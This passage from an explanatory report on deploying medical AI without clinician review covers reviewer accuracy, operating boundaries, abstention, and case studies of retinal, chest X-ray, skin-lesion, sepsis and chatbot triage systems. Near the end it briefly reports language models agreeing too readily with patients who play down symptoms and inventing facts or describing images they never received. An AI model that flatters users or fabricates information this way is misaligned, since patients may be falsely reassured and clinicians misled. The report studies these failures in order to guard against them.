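The results allow a crude estimate of *c* and *f*. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians must have got about 62% of those cases right to average 76.1% overall, so *c* is about 0.6. The control group got 9.5% of cases wrong despite error-free advice, so *f* is about 0.1. With these values, review would lower the error rate only if the AI was wrong in more than about 13% of cases. The estimate treats diagnosing with optional advice as review, and some physicians may not have read the advice. Still, it supports Emanuel's side when the AI is very accurate and all errors count equally.

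These values can't be assumed to hold for prescription renewals. A developer can measure them on the real task during a supervised phase by recording every override and asking independent clinicians to judge who was right, without telling them which answer was the AI's. The clinicians should also judge a sample of the outputs the reviewer accepted, because overrides don't reveal the errors the reviewer missed.

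A high approval rate can't replace this work. If *e* is 4%, *c* is 50% and *f* is 1%, the reviewer accepts about 97% of outputs, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it accepts 100%. Near-perfect agreement during supervision could therefore mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes or that nobody is checking it properly.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability can also decline over time. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Emanuel and his co-authors see such losses as a reason to expect doctors to become worse reviewers. If they are right, a value of *c* measured in the first months of a programme may be too high a few years later.

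But removing doctors from routine decisions would also deprive them of practice. Clinicians would still have to take over the cases an unsupervised system can't handle, which are likely to be harder than average. A doctor who no longer sees ordinary renewals would have less experience of what is normal when judging unusual ones. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. The ACP warns that dependence on AI could undermine doctors' abilities, according to ICT&health. This loss of skill is a reason to plan how clinicians will stay competent, whichever side is right about review.

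### Why a weak safeguard needs a replacement

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time to evaluate AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. They often fail to notice a flawed or biased model, even with tools meant to expose its flaws, and the problem is worst in rushed and poorly funded clinics. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) likewise warns that human review is not always effective and consistent.

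Incentives can make the reviewer's job even harder. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that marks a cyst on a thyroid scan as highly suspicious when the doctor judges it to be harmless. If she accepts the tool's verdict, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

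A clinician who misses most of an AI's errors can still reduce the overall error rate, so poor review alone doesn't justify removing her. Suppose an AI is wrong 4% of the time, and a hurried reviewer corrects only a quarter of its errors and overrides 0.5% of its correct outputs. Her review still lowers the error rate from 4% to about 3.5%.

Price gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. Researchers found that it worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. A hospital that tests the algorithm on its own patients before using it, or an auditor who compares results across sites, can discover this problem, which a doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly notice.

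Price therefore proposes system-wide safeguards. He wants regulators to test AI with minimal help from clinicians, as an independent tool for places with little medical expertise, and experts to audit random samples after release. Where clinicians stay in the loop, he would give them a limited, clearly defined role, with training and support. His argument favours unsupervised use only after somebody has built and tested these safeguards, so it doesn't support a developer who cites the weakness of human review but offers nothing in its place.

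### What else the clinician was doing

Audits and automated checks could replace much of the error correction that clinicians do, but not everything else they contribute. Comparisons between AI alone and AI with review tend to leave out these other contributions.

Clinicians notice things nobody asked about, such as a daughter's strep infection that was missing from the AI's note in the Doctronic preprint. A comment under Prasad's post suggests that doctors appear to add little in studies that use written cases because a complete and accurate case leaves them nothing to discover.

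Clinicians also examine patients, and their findings become part of what the AI reads. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clinician's thinking affects a model's answer. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. An expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. When the researchers left that diagnosis out and supplied misleading reasoning, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost none.

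Clinicians' notes can therefore make a system look better or worse than it would be alone, as may have happened in the Boston emergency department study. To establish the fourth premise, a developer has to test the system using only the information it will have when it works without a clinician.

Follow-up is easy to overlook because it happens after the decision that evaluators score. An AI could contact patients who miss a blood test, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinic, but only if it is designed to do so.

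Finally, a clinician answers for the result. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the ACP, in its ethics paper, holds that AI cannot be accountable. A doctor's signature is a poor substitute for real accountability if she approves hundreds of outputs a day and cannot change the software, because she takes the blame without being able to prevent the next error. Whatever the law requires, a patient harmed by an unsupervised decision needs someone who can explain it, put it right, and stop the system from harming others in the same way.

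## Operating boundaries and built-in constraints

A medical AI system's operating boundary is the set of stated conditions outside which it must not decide alone. When nobody checks each case, the developer has to settle in advance which cases the system must hand over. The boundary is narrower than the intended use. For example, a retinal screening system may be intended for people with diabetes, but a patient with diabetes can still fall outside its boundary because a cataract blurs the photograph.

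The table shows what a boundary might contain for an imaginary service that renews blood-pressure tablets by text chat.

| Part of the boundary | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who are not pregnant and have no kidney disease |
| Condition | High blood pressure that a doctor has already diagnosed |
| Permitted actions | Renew the same drug at the same dose for up to 90 days |
| Inputs and their quality | A blood-pressure reading from the past month and a kidney test from the past year, both from the medical record |
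| Setting | Clinics that share their records with the service |
| Language | English and Spanish, if the developer tested both |
| Time limits | A decision lapses after 24 hours if the pharmacy has not received it |
| Available downstream | A clinician who can see the patient within a week |

The last row is easy to forget because it concerns other people's work, but a correct referral doesn't help a patient who can't get an appointment.

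### Written and enforced boundaries

A boundary that exists only in the instructions depends on people following them. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of DERM, Skin Analytics' software for assessing photographs of skin lesions, at two English hospitals. An audit found that staff had taken a small number of photographs with an unapproved lens. The researchers kept those images in their analysis, so the software had apparently accepted them.

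An instruction to a language model is also only a written boundary. A developer can instruct the model never to prescribe for children, but the model may misread a patient's age or fail to follow the instruction in a long conversation. The program that sends prescriptions can enforce the boundary by rejecting every order for a patient under 18, whatever the model produces.

Software can enforce an operating boundary only if it has the data needed to check it. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that its platform can automatically send patients with brown or black skin to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. This works only if someone has recorded the patient's skin type. At the larger of the two hospitals, where recording was optional, skin type was missing for 63% of lesions under DERM's first version and 35% under its second. Software that enforces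 a boundary should therefore hand the case to a clinician when the information it needs is missing.

### From request to decision

Suppose a patient asks the imaginary service for more tablets. Before the model processes the request, a separate step checks the inputs. If the last kidney test is 14 months old, the service asks for a new one. The software then compares the request with a fixed list of permitted drugs and actions, as Utah's prescribing pilots do. A request for a drug that isn't on the list goes to a clinician, regardless of the model's confidence.

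If the model decides to renew a prescription, the decision still has to pass the hard stops, which are rules in ordinary code outside the model. For example, a hard stop might block the renewal if the patient's blood potassium is above a set level. Hard stops work even when the model has misinterpreted the conversation, because the model can't change the code. But they can't catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

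The model may also abstain, or decline to decide, when its confidence is too low. Abstention protects the patient only if the service then escalates the case to a named person who can act on it by a set time. For example, the duty pharmacist might have four hours to respond before the case passes to the duty doctor, with priority for patients who are about to run out of medication. The clinic also needs enough staff to handle these cases. If the service receives 1,000 requests a day and escalates 20% of them, and each takes six minutes, clinicians will spend 20 hours a day on them.

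Some errors will get through, so it helps if the system's actions can be reversed. Renewing a prescription for 30 days instead of 12 months shortens the time a mistake can cause harm, and an hour's delay before the order reaches the pharmacy leaves time to cancel it. A false all-clear from a screening test is much harder to reverse because the patient may not come back for a year.

The developer also has to choose a safe state, which is what the system does when a component fails. If the connection to the laboratory breaks, the renewal service should send every request to the clinic. Stopping automated decisions is not safe for every task. Someone who relies on an app for insulin doses still needs to know how much to inject, so the safe state might be a backup plan that the physician set beforehand, with a phone number to call.

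### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe how a system with abstention performs:

coverage = cases decided ÷ all cases that arrive

selective risk = wrong decisions ÷ cases decided

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases and gives each answer a confidence score. The developer sets a threshold, and the system abstains whenever the score is below it.

| Threshold | Cases decided | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk |
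|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 5% |
| 80% | 9,000 | 90% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 7,000 | 70% | 40 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 4,000 | 40% | 4 | 0.1% |

A higher threshold makes the decisions safer but gives clinicians more work, and they have to review more cases for each additional error avoided. The first 1,000 abstentions remove 300 errors, or about one for every three cases a clinician has to see. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% removes 36 more errors but sends clinicians 3,000 more cases, or about 83 for each error. The right threshold depends on how serious the errors are and what else the clinicians could be doing.

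Changing the threshold can't fix the four errors in the last row, because the system was highly confident in those answers. Abstention relies on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the mistake that produced the wrong answer may also distort this estimate. A model that has learned an outdated dose rule will apply it with full confidence. A similar problem arises when the input lacks the necessary information. DERM's first version classified two melanomas as benign because they lay beneath the skin and had caused no change at the surface. The photographs contained nothing that could have lowered the software's confidence. A panel later judged that the lesions had been unsuitable for the service.

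Because a model can be confident and wrong, developers need some exclusions that don't depend on its confidence, such as a rule that a clinician must examine any lump under the skin. To identify possible exclusions, someone has to check a sample of the model's confident decisions, since these errors don't appear among the cases it declined to decide.

### LumineticsCore

In 2018 the FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* gives the system's current name as LumineticsCore. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. IDx, which made the system, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied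 IDx access to it until the results were final.

The trial was limited to people with diabetes who were at least 22 years old and had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, since these people need an eye specialist anyway. The system gave one of two disease results, "more than mild" retinopathy detected or not detected. It did not check for other eye diseases, so a negative result did not mean the eyes were healthy. For example, the system did not flag 6 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

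The software also required photographs of sufficient quality. An operator with four hours' training took four photographs, and a separate algorithm checked their quality within seconds. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more attempts. If the photographs were still too poor, the system reported insufficient quality and gave no diagnosis.

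These limits made the safety claim testable. Because the system assessed a defined disease and gave only two answers, experts at a reading centre could independently determine the correct answer using better photographs and retinal scans. The researchers also set minimum performance in advance, requiring a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7% respectively. Its sensitivity in this trial, which took place in ordinary clinics, was noticeably lower than the 97% an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset.

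The system produced a diagnosis for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded. It missed 25 of the 198 people with disease, so about one in 23 of its 581 negative results was wrong. This rate is high, although the trial had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and the system found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

Of the 33 people with inadequate photographs, 10 had the disease. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, the whole process catches 183 of 208 people with disease, or 88%. If nobody follows them up, it catches 173, or 83%. The difference comes entirely from what the clinic does after the software abstains.

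Coverage was much lower in a German diabetes hospital, where IDx-DR produced a diagnosis for only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*). The software rejected the images of 26.1% of patients, and staff could not take a full set for another 10.5%. The researchers ruled out eye drops because they can be dangerous for some patients, and did not allow a second attempt after a rejection. They also included children and people already treated for retinopathy. In the US trial, nearly a quarter of patients had needed eye drops to get a result, so the lack of them alone could explain much of the difference in coverage.

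The patients without a diagnosis were older on average, and staff failed to get a full set of images for 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The system underestimated the severity in only 4.8% of the patients it did diagnose, but a clinic that looked only at this figure would overlook many of the people who most needed a specialist. The operator's skill also mattered. The software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

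### ChestLink

Oxipit's ChestLink software reports normal chest X-rays. The imaging company Sectra acquired Oxipit in April 2026, and its *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* states that the software handles only adults' X-rays and that any it does not find normal go to a radiologist. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports that ChestLink issues a final report only when it is highly confident that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and that Oxipit expected it to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

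This boundary excludes the hardest part of a radiologist's job, which is deciding what an abnormality is. It also leaves one dangerous error, an abnormal X-ray reported as normal. Radiologists can check for this error by rereading the X-rays the software cleared. Sending a normal X-ray to a radiologist takes up the radiologist's time but doesn't harm the patient, so the developer can set a very cautious threshold.

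Oxipit (2022) announced that Finnish researchers had run ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays from primary care, with a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no critical findings missed. If these terms have their usual meaning, the software passed 99.8% of abnormal X-rays to a radiologist and cleared about a third of the normal ones. The selective risk, meaning the share of automatic reports that are wrong, depends on how common abnormalities are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* estimates that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality. About one in 18,000 automatic reports would be wrong at 1%, and one in 730 at 20%, even if the software performed equally well in both settings. A hospital ward is therefore riskier than a screening programme, and the operating boundary should specify the setting in which the developer tested the software.

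The number of X-rays in a study also overstates the evidence about automatic reports, because the software would report only some of them. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients, in which the software could have removed up to 28% of normal X-rays from radiologists' work. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said that his group could not find any major mistakes. But even if every patient had been healthy, the software would have cleared only about 430 X-rays. By the rule of three, finding no major mistakes in 430 automatic reports is consistent with a rate of up to 0.7%. The Finnish study is stronger because the software would have produced roughly 3,000 automatic reports, enough to exclude a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

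### DERM

DERM works in the urgent referral route for suspected skin cancer in England's National Health Service (NHS). If it classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the urgent route without a dermatologist seeing the photographs. If it suspects cancer or a precancerous lesion, a dermatologist reviews the case. DERM labels each lesion with the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses a fixed threshold, even when a harmless one is more likely.

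DERM's operating boundary excludes children, rashes, and lesions that are ulcerated, too large for the lens, previously biopsied, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. It also excludes lesions under the nails, on the palms and soles, and on mucous membranes. Trained staff, not the software, decide whether a lesion is eligible. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, report that 3,575 cases at the two hospitals never received a DERM assessment. The reasons included lesions that were too large (786 cases) or open or ulcerated (693), and network or image problems (498).

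Coverage looks higher when such exclusions are left out of the count. At the larger hospital, DERM's second version marked 1,486 of the 3,603 cases it assessed for discharge, or 41%. The share falls to 31% when the 1,200 cases it never assessed are included, and a hospital needs this lower figure to plan its staffing.

A benign result is a specific claim that a second reader, a biopsy or a later return to the clinic can show to be wrong. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked for or with Skin Analytics, a dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge. At the larger hospital, later checks found 11 cancers among the 1,393 cases marked by the first version, or one in 127, and none among the 1,486 marked by the second. Better software had raised coverage while apparently lowering the risk, which a change of threshold alone can't do. However, the second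 version caught only 87.4% of all lesions that needed referral, compared with 93.4% for the first, because it called more precancerous lesions benign. Thomas and colleagues also accept that more missed cancers may have emerged later, as many results were still pending.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) is newer and less reassuring. It followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM received at a hospital in north-west England. The images of 208 were unsuitable for analysis. Dermatologists reviewed another 311 after DERM had suggested a diagnosis. Four of these that DERM had classified as benign turned out to be cancer, though none was a melanoma. They made up about 1.3% of the 311, with a margin of error from roughly 0.4% to 3.3%. The researchers think removing human review may be premature. One hospital's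 first three months can't settle the matter, but they are relevant to any hospital starting to use DERM.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allows DERM to be used under certain conditions. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) recommends it for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. The guidance calls for regular monitoring and for a health professional to review cases involving black or brown skin. The studies included very few such patients. Thomas and colleagues had a final diagnosis for only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and just one was a basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. DERM correctly referred it, but sensitivity cannot be reliably estimated from one case. Keeping a clinician for this group is sensible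 because nobody has yet been able to properly test how well DERM works for them.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential evidence gaps: accuracy in people with black or brown skin, and the effect on costs, waiting times and dermatologists' workload. It asks for separate data on autonomous use and use with human review. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to answer these questions. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second reader, then to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This advice is sound but vague, because it sets no maximum rate of ineligible lesions or poor images for sites to meet before they make that move.

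### Whether a conversation can have a boundary

AI systems that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays or images of moles take standard inputs and have a short list of possible answers. A general health chatbot has no such limits on what patients can type or how it can reply.

Developers can still limit what such a system does. Dinc and Ardic note in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that many medical agents work within a predefined set of actions and need a human's explicit approval for high-impact ones. These limits don't have to restrict the conversation. For example, a patient might discuss her diet, her job and her fear of needles with an insulin app that can change her dose only within limits a physician has set. Ordinary code can enforce those limits, and testers can check them without anticipating every sentence she might write.

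Restricting a system to a list of permitted actions cannot prevent all harm, because in medicine words alone can do harm. Suppose a man renewing his blood-pressure tablets mentions that he gets indigestion when he climbs stairs, which could be a sign of heart disease. The renewal may be on the permitted list and pass every hard stop, but if the system tells him to try an antacid, he may not see a doctor until he has a heart attack. The system took no forbidden action, but it failed to recognise that the conversation had moved outside its permitted scope. Recognising this would itself have required an unsupervised clinical judgement.

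Medical chatbots have no good equivalent of the image-quality check. Software can detect that a retinal photograph is blurred without determining whether the patient has retinopathy. But if a patient leaves out an important fact, as participants in Bean and colleagues' study often did, the chat may still seem clear and coherent.

Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*. They accept that patients can use fixed-protocol tools, such as Rejoyn for symptoms of depression, largely without clinical monitoring. For open-ended conversational AI, they want a clinician or care coordinator to remain responsible for the patient. They also want the system to recognise acute risk and automatically alert a designated clinical contact, but acknowledge that comprehensive, validated protocols for this do not yet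 exist.

A developer can narrow the gap. The software could ask every patient the same questions about chest pain, fainting and new medicines, and send any "yes" to a clinician. It could take test results and prescriptions from records instead of relying on the patient's memory. The developer could also write several thousand messages that should trigger escalation, phrased in the varied and indirect ways patients write, and count how many the system misses. This would measure the boundary's error rate, at least for the kinds of message the developer thought to include.

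Each of these measures makes the system less flexible, more like a form and less like a general chatbot. That is reasonable for a service that renews a few drugs, which can have an enforceable boundary even if patients use it by chatting. A system that answers any health question from anyone can't yet have such a boundary, because its developer can't list the cases it must hand over or rely on it to recognise them.

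## Failure modes and the documents that record them

An operating boundary excludes only the dangers that somebody has identified. To find these dangers, a developer has to study failure modes, the specific ways a system can fail, each with a cause and an effect on the patient. For example, a prescription renewal service might treat a missing blood test as a normal one, so that a patient with failing kidneys keeps getting a drug that could stop her heart. A developer can fix that, or at least test for it. An error rate of 5% is not a failure mode, because it doesn't specify a cause or an effect.

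Averages hide failure modes because the most dangerous situations are usually a small part of a test. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT did best, and its advice on how urgently someone needed care was acceptable in 80% of 90 responses. But when the researchers checked 30 responses for a complete answer to a crisis, only 12 contained one.

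Some failures begin with a user who deliberately misuses the system, and a developer should record these alongside the honest mistakes.

### Epic's sepsis model

One of the best-studied failures in medical AI is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model estimated each patient's risk from their health record and alerted staff, but clinicians made the decisions.

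Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and got 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at the usual alarm settings, flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

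A gap like this often comes from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use. A model learns how records relate to outcomes at particular hospitals, and that relationship can change where patients, equipment or habits of care differ. But some of the gap for Epic's sepsis tool had another cause. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers accepted Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered the billing codes it used to define sepsis imprecise. Changing the reference standard, in this case the definition of sepsis, can change a tool's score even on the same patients.

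The model was also prone to shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a clue that happens to accompany the disease in its data. The clue here was the clinicians' own judgement. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the order enters the record and the model can raise its score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of this problem in 77,000 adults, in which the AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment.

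In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had published findings that the model improved patients' outcomes. The model could have that effect, since an alarm may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But better outcomes wouldn't show that the model detects sepsis before the doctor does.

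Clinicians' actions can account for much of a model's predictive accuracy. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic and administrative data, such as what the hospital charged for on the first day. Without test results or vital signs, these models predicted in-hospital deaths with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results for models that used the full record.

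Developers routinely check whether a model has used information from the future, but Yang and colleagues point out that such checks can't catch this shortcut, because the doctor's order was already in the record when the model read it. To detect it, a developer has to measure performance separately for the period before anyone suspected the disease. This matters most for an unsupervised system, because if no clinician is looking after the patient, there may be no orders for the model to use.

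Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on the shortcut.

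Differences between hospitals remain a problem even after tuning. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss more patients if it copied Emory's setting. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct. In August 2025, four years after the first warning, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

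### Missing facts, missing steps and invented facts

Software can treat missing information as normal even if nobody intended it to. A rule that blocks a renewal when potassium is above 5.5 will let the renewal through if there is no potassium result. A language model that finds no bad news in a record may likewise conclude that the patient is well. In CliniCARE-Bench, seven of 16 AI systems ruled out an infection that nobody had tested for.

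Evaluators can hide the same problem by leaving out incomplete cases. Epic's new sepsis model gives erratic scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The alarm caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. No alarm could have given much warning about people who were already septic when they arrived, but a hospital that reads only the 60% figure may expect the alarm to catch more of its sepsis cases than it will.

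A system can also leave out a step the patient needs. A clinician may not notice, because an incomplete plan can read as well as a complete one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured omissions along with harmful recommendations. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, changing details to protect patients' privacy. They then listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale that covered both whether a doctor should take it and how much harm a mistake could do. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most serious rating.

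The researchers then requested a plan for each case from 20 language models and from four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. An AI grader compared the plans with the physicians' ratings and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

| Source of the plan | Share of cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Best system | 2.9% |
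| Worst system | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so a test that looked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of the potential harm. The worst system's result is also poorer than it looks. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so the 63% of cases in which doing nothing was not a severe error contained no step whose omission would have counted as severe.

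These are potential harms in written plans, and the grading was strict. The grader often recorded an omission when a plan implied a step without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a treating doctor might provide anyway. Strict grading is reasonable for unsupervised use, since nobody would supply what the system left out. The comparison with doing nothing is less useful for judging unsupervised use, because all of these patients already had a doctor and most of their problems were puzzling but not urgent.

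Wu and colleagues also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that should not have affected the plan. All the models did worse on them. A test with only one version of each case would not reveal this weakness.

Language models sometimes invent facts because they generate plausible text even when they lack the information to support it. The Doctronic preprint reported no invented diagnoses or treatments, but high average scores have hidden fabrication elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models scored highly on questions about medical images without receiving the images, and other work in which models confidently described images they had not been given. To limit this risk, a prescribing service can require each test result the model uses to match an entry in the patient's record, and use ordinary code to check.

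### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give members of the public guidance on their health, including how urgently to see a clinician. It does not order treatment, but a triage service that made decisions unsupervised could fail in the same ways. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical situations. They wrote each one twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

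This produced 960 responses. Three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care, and in half the cases they accepted only one answer. The table shows the results for those cases.

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

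Overall accuracy was 66%, but that figure does not show how often the system underestimated emergencies. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers suggest that the system has trouble when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

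The result is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because all 64 responses came from two situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the system made no such error. The test shows that the failure mode exists but doesn't measure how often patients would encounter it.

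The format of the test may also have affected the result, since the system had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other models on one version of each of the 60 cases. In the original format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages, the figure was 50% when the models answered freely and 21% when they answered with a letter.

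All the free-text errors were recommendations to get same-day care, which the graders had to treat as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their study neither confirms nor refutes its failures. But it shows that a developer should test the output that will be used in practice. If a letter determines the patient's appointment, the test should require a letter. If the patient reads a paragraph of advice, clinicians should judge the paragraph and any questions the system asks.

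Studies of AI triage tools in primary care report better results. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found rates of underestimated urgency from 2% to 17%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. However, even correct advice does not ensure that patients seek emergency care. In one study, 53% of people whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

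A second safeguard in ChatGPT Health, a banner linking to a suicide helpline, was unreliable. One test case involved a man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. When the case described only his symptoms, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none, although these have no bearing on whether he needed the helpline.

The same study provides some evidence of undue agreement, which is when a system gives in to what a patient says or seems to want. Language models may learn to be too agreeable because they are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed in 8 of 240 responses when friends or family had made no comment, and in 32 of 240 when they had played down the symptoms. Only 21 of those 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the changes were not consistently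 towards false reassurance. Of the 32 recommendations that changed when symptoms were played down, 30 were still acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect in the clear cases.

### What each document is for

Developers and hospitals use several kinds of document to record such problems. They overlap, and none is enough alone.

A model card is a developer's short description of a model, covering its intended use, the data behind it, its results for different groups, and its known limits. A hospital can use it to rule out an unsuitable product quickly. But the card covers only the model, while patients depend on the whole service, including its instructions, code, laboratory connections and staff. A completely accurate card for the language model inside a renewal service could still fail to mention that the service ignores missing blood tests.

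A hazard log lists the failure modes of the whole service, with the severity, likelihood, controls and remaining risk of each. Its owner updates it whenever the service changes or something goes wrong. It can contain only the hazards that someone has thought of or encountered.

One way to identify failure modes is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. A team goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. Many teams then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to set priorities. This can rank a less severe failure above a fatal one. For example, a fatal overdose that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a delayed reply might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. It is safer to require a control for every hazard that could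 kill, whatever its total score. Teams using FMEA also tend to consider failures one at a time, so they may miss harm that arises only when two things go wrong together.

A safety case uses this material to argue that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that a service never renews a drug without a recent blood test might rest on a code review and the results of 600 test requests. This structure makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see than a folder of test reports does. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Someone with no stake in the approval should try to refute the argument.

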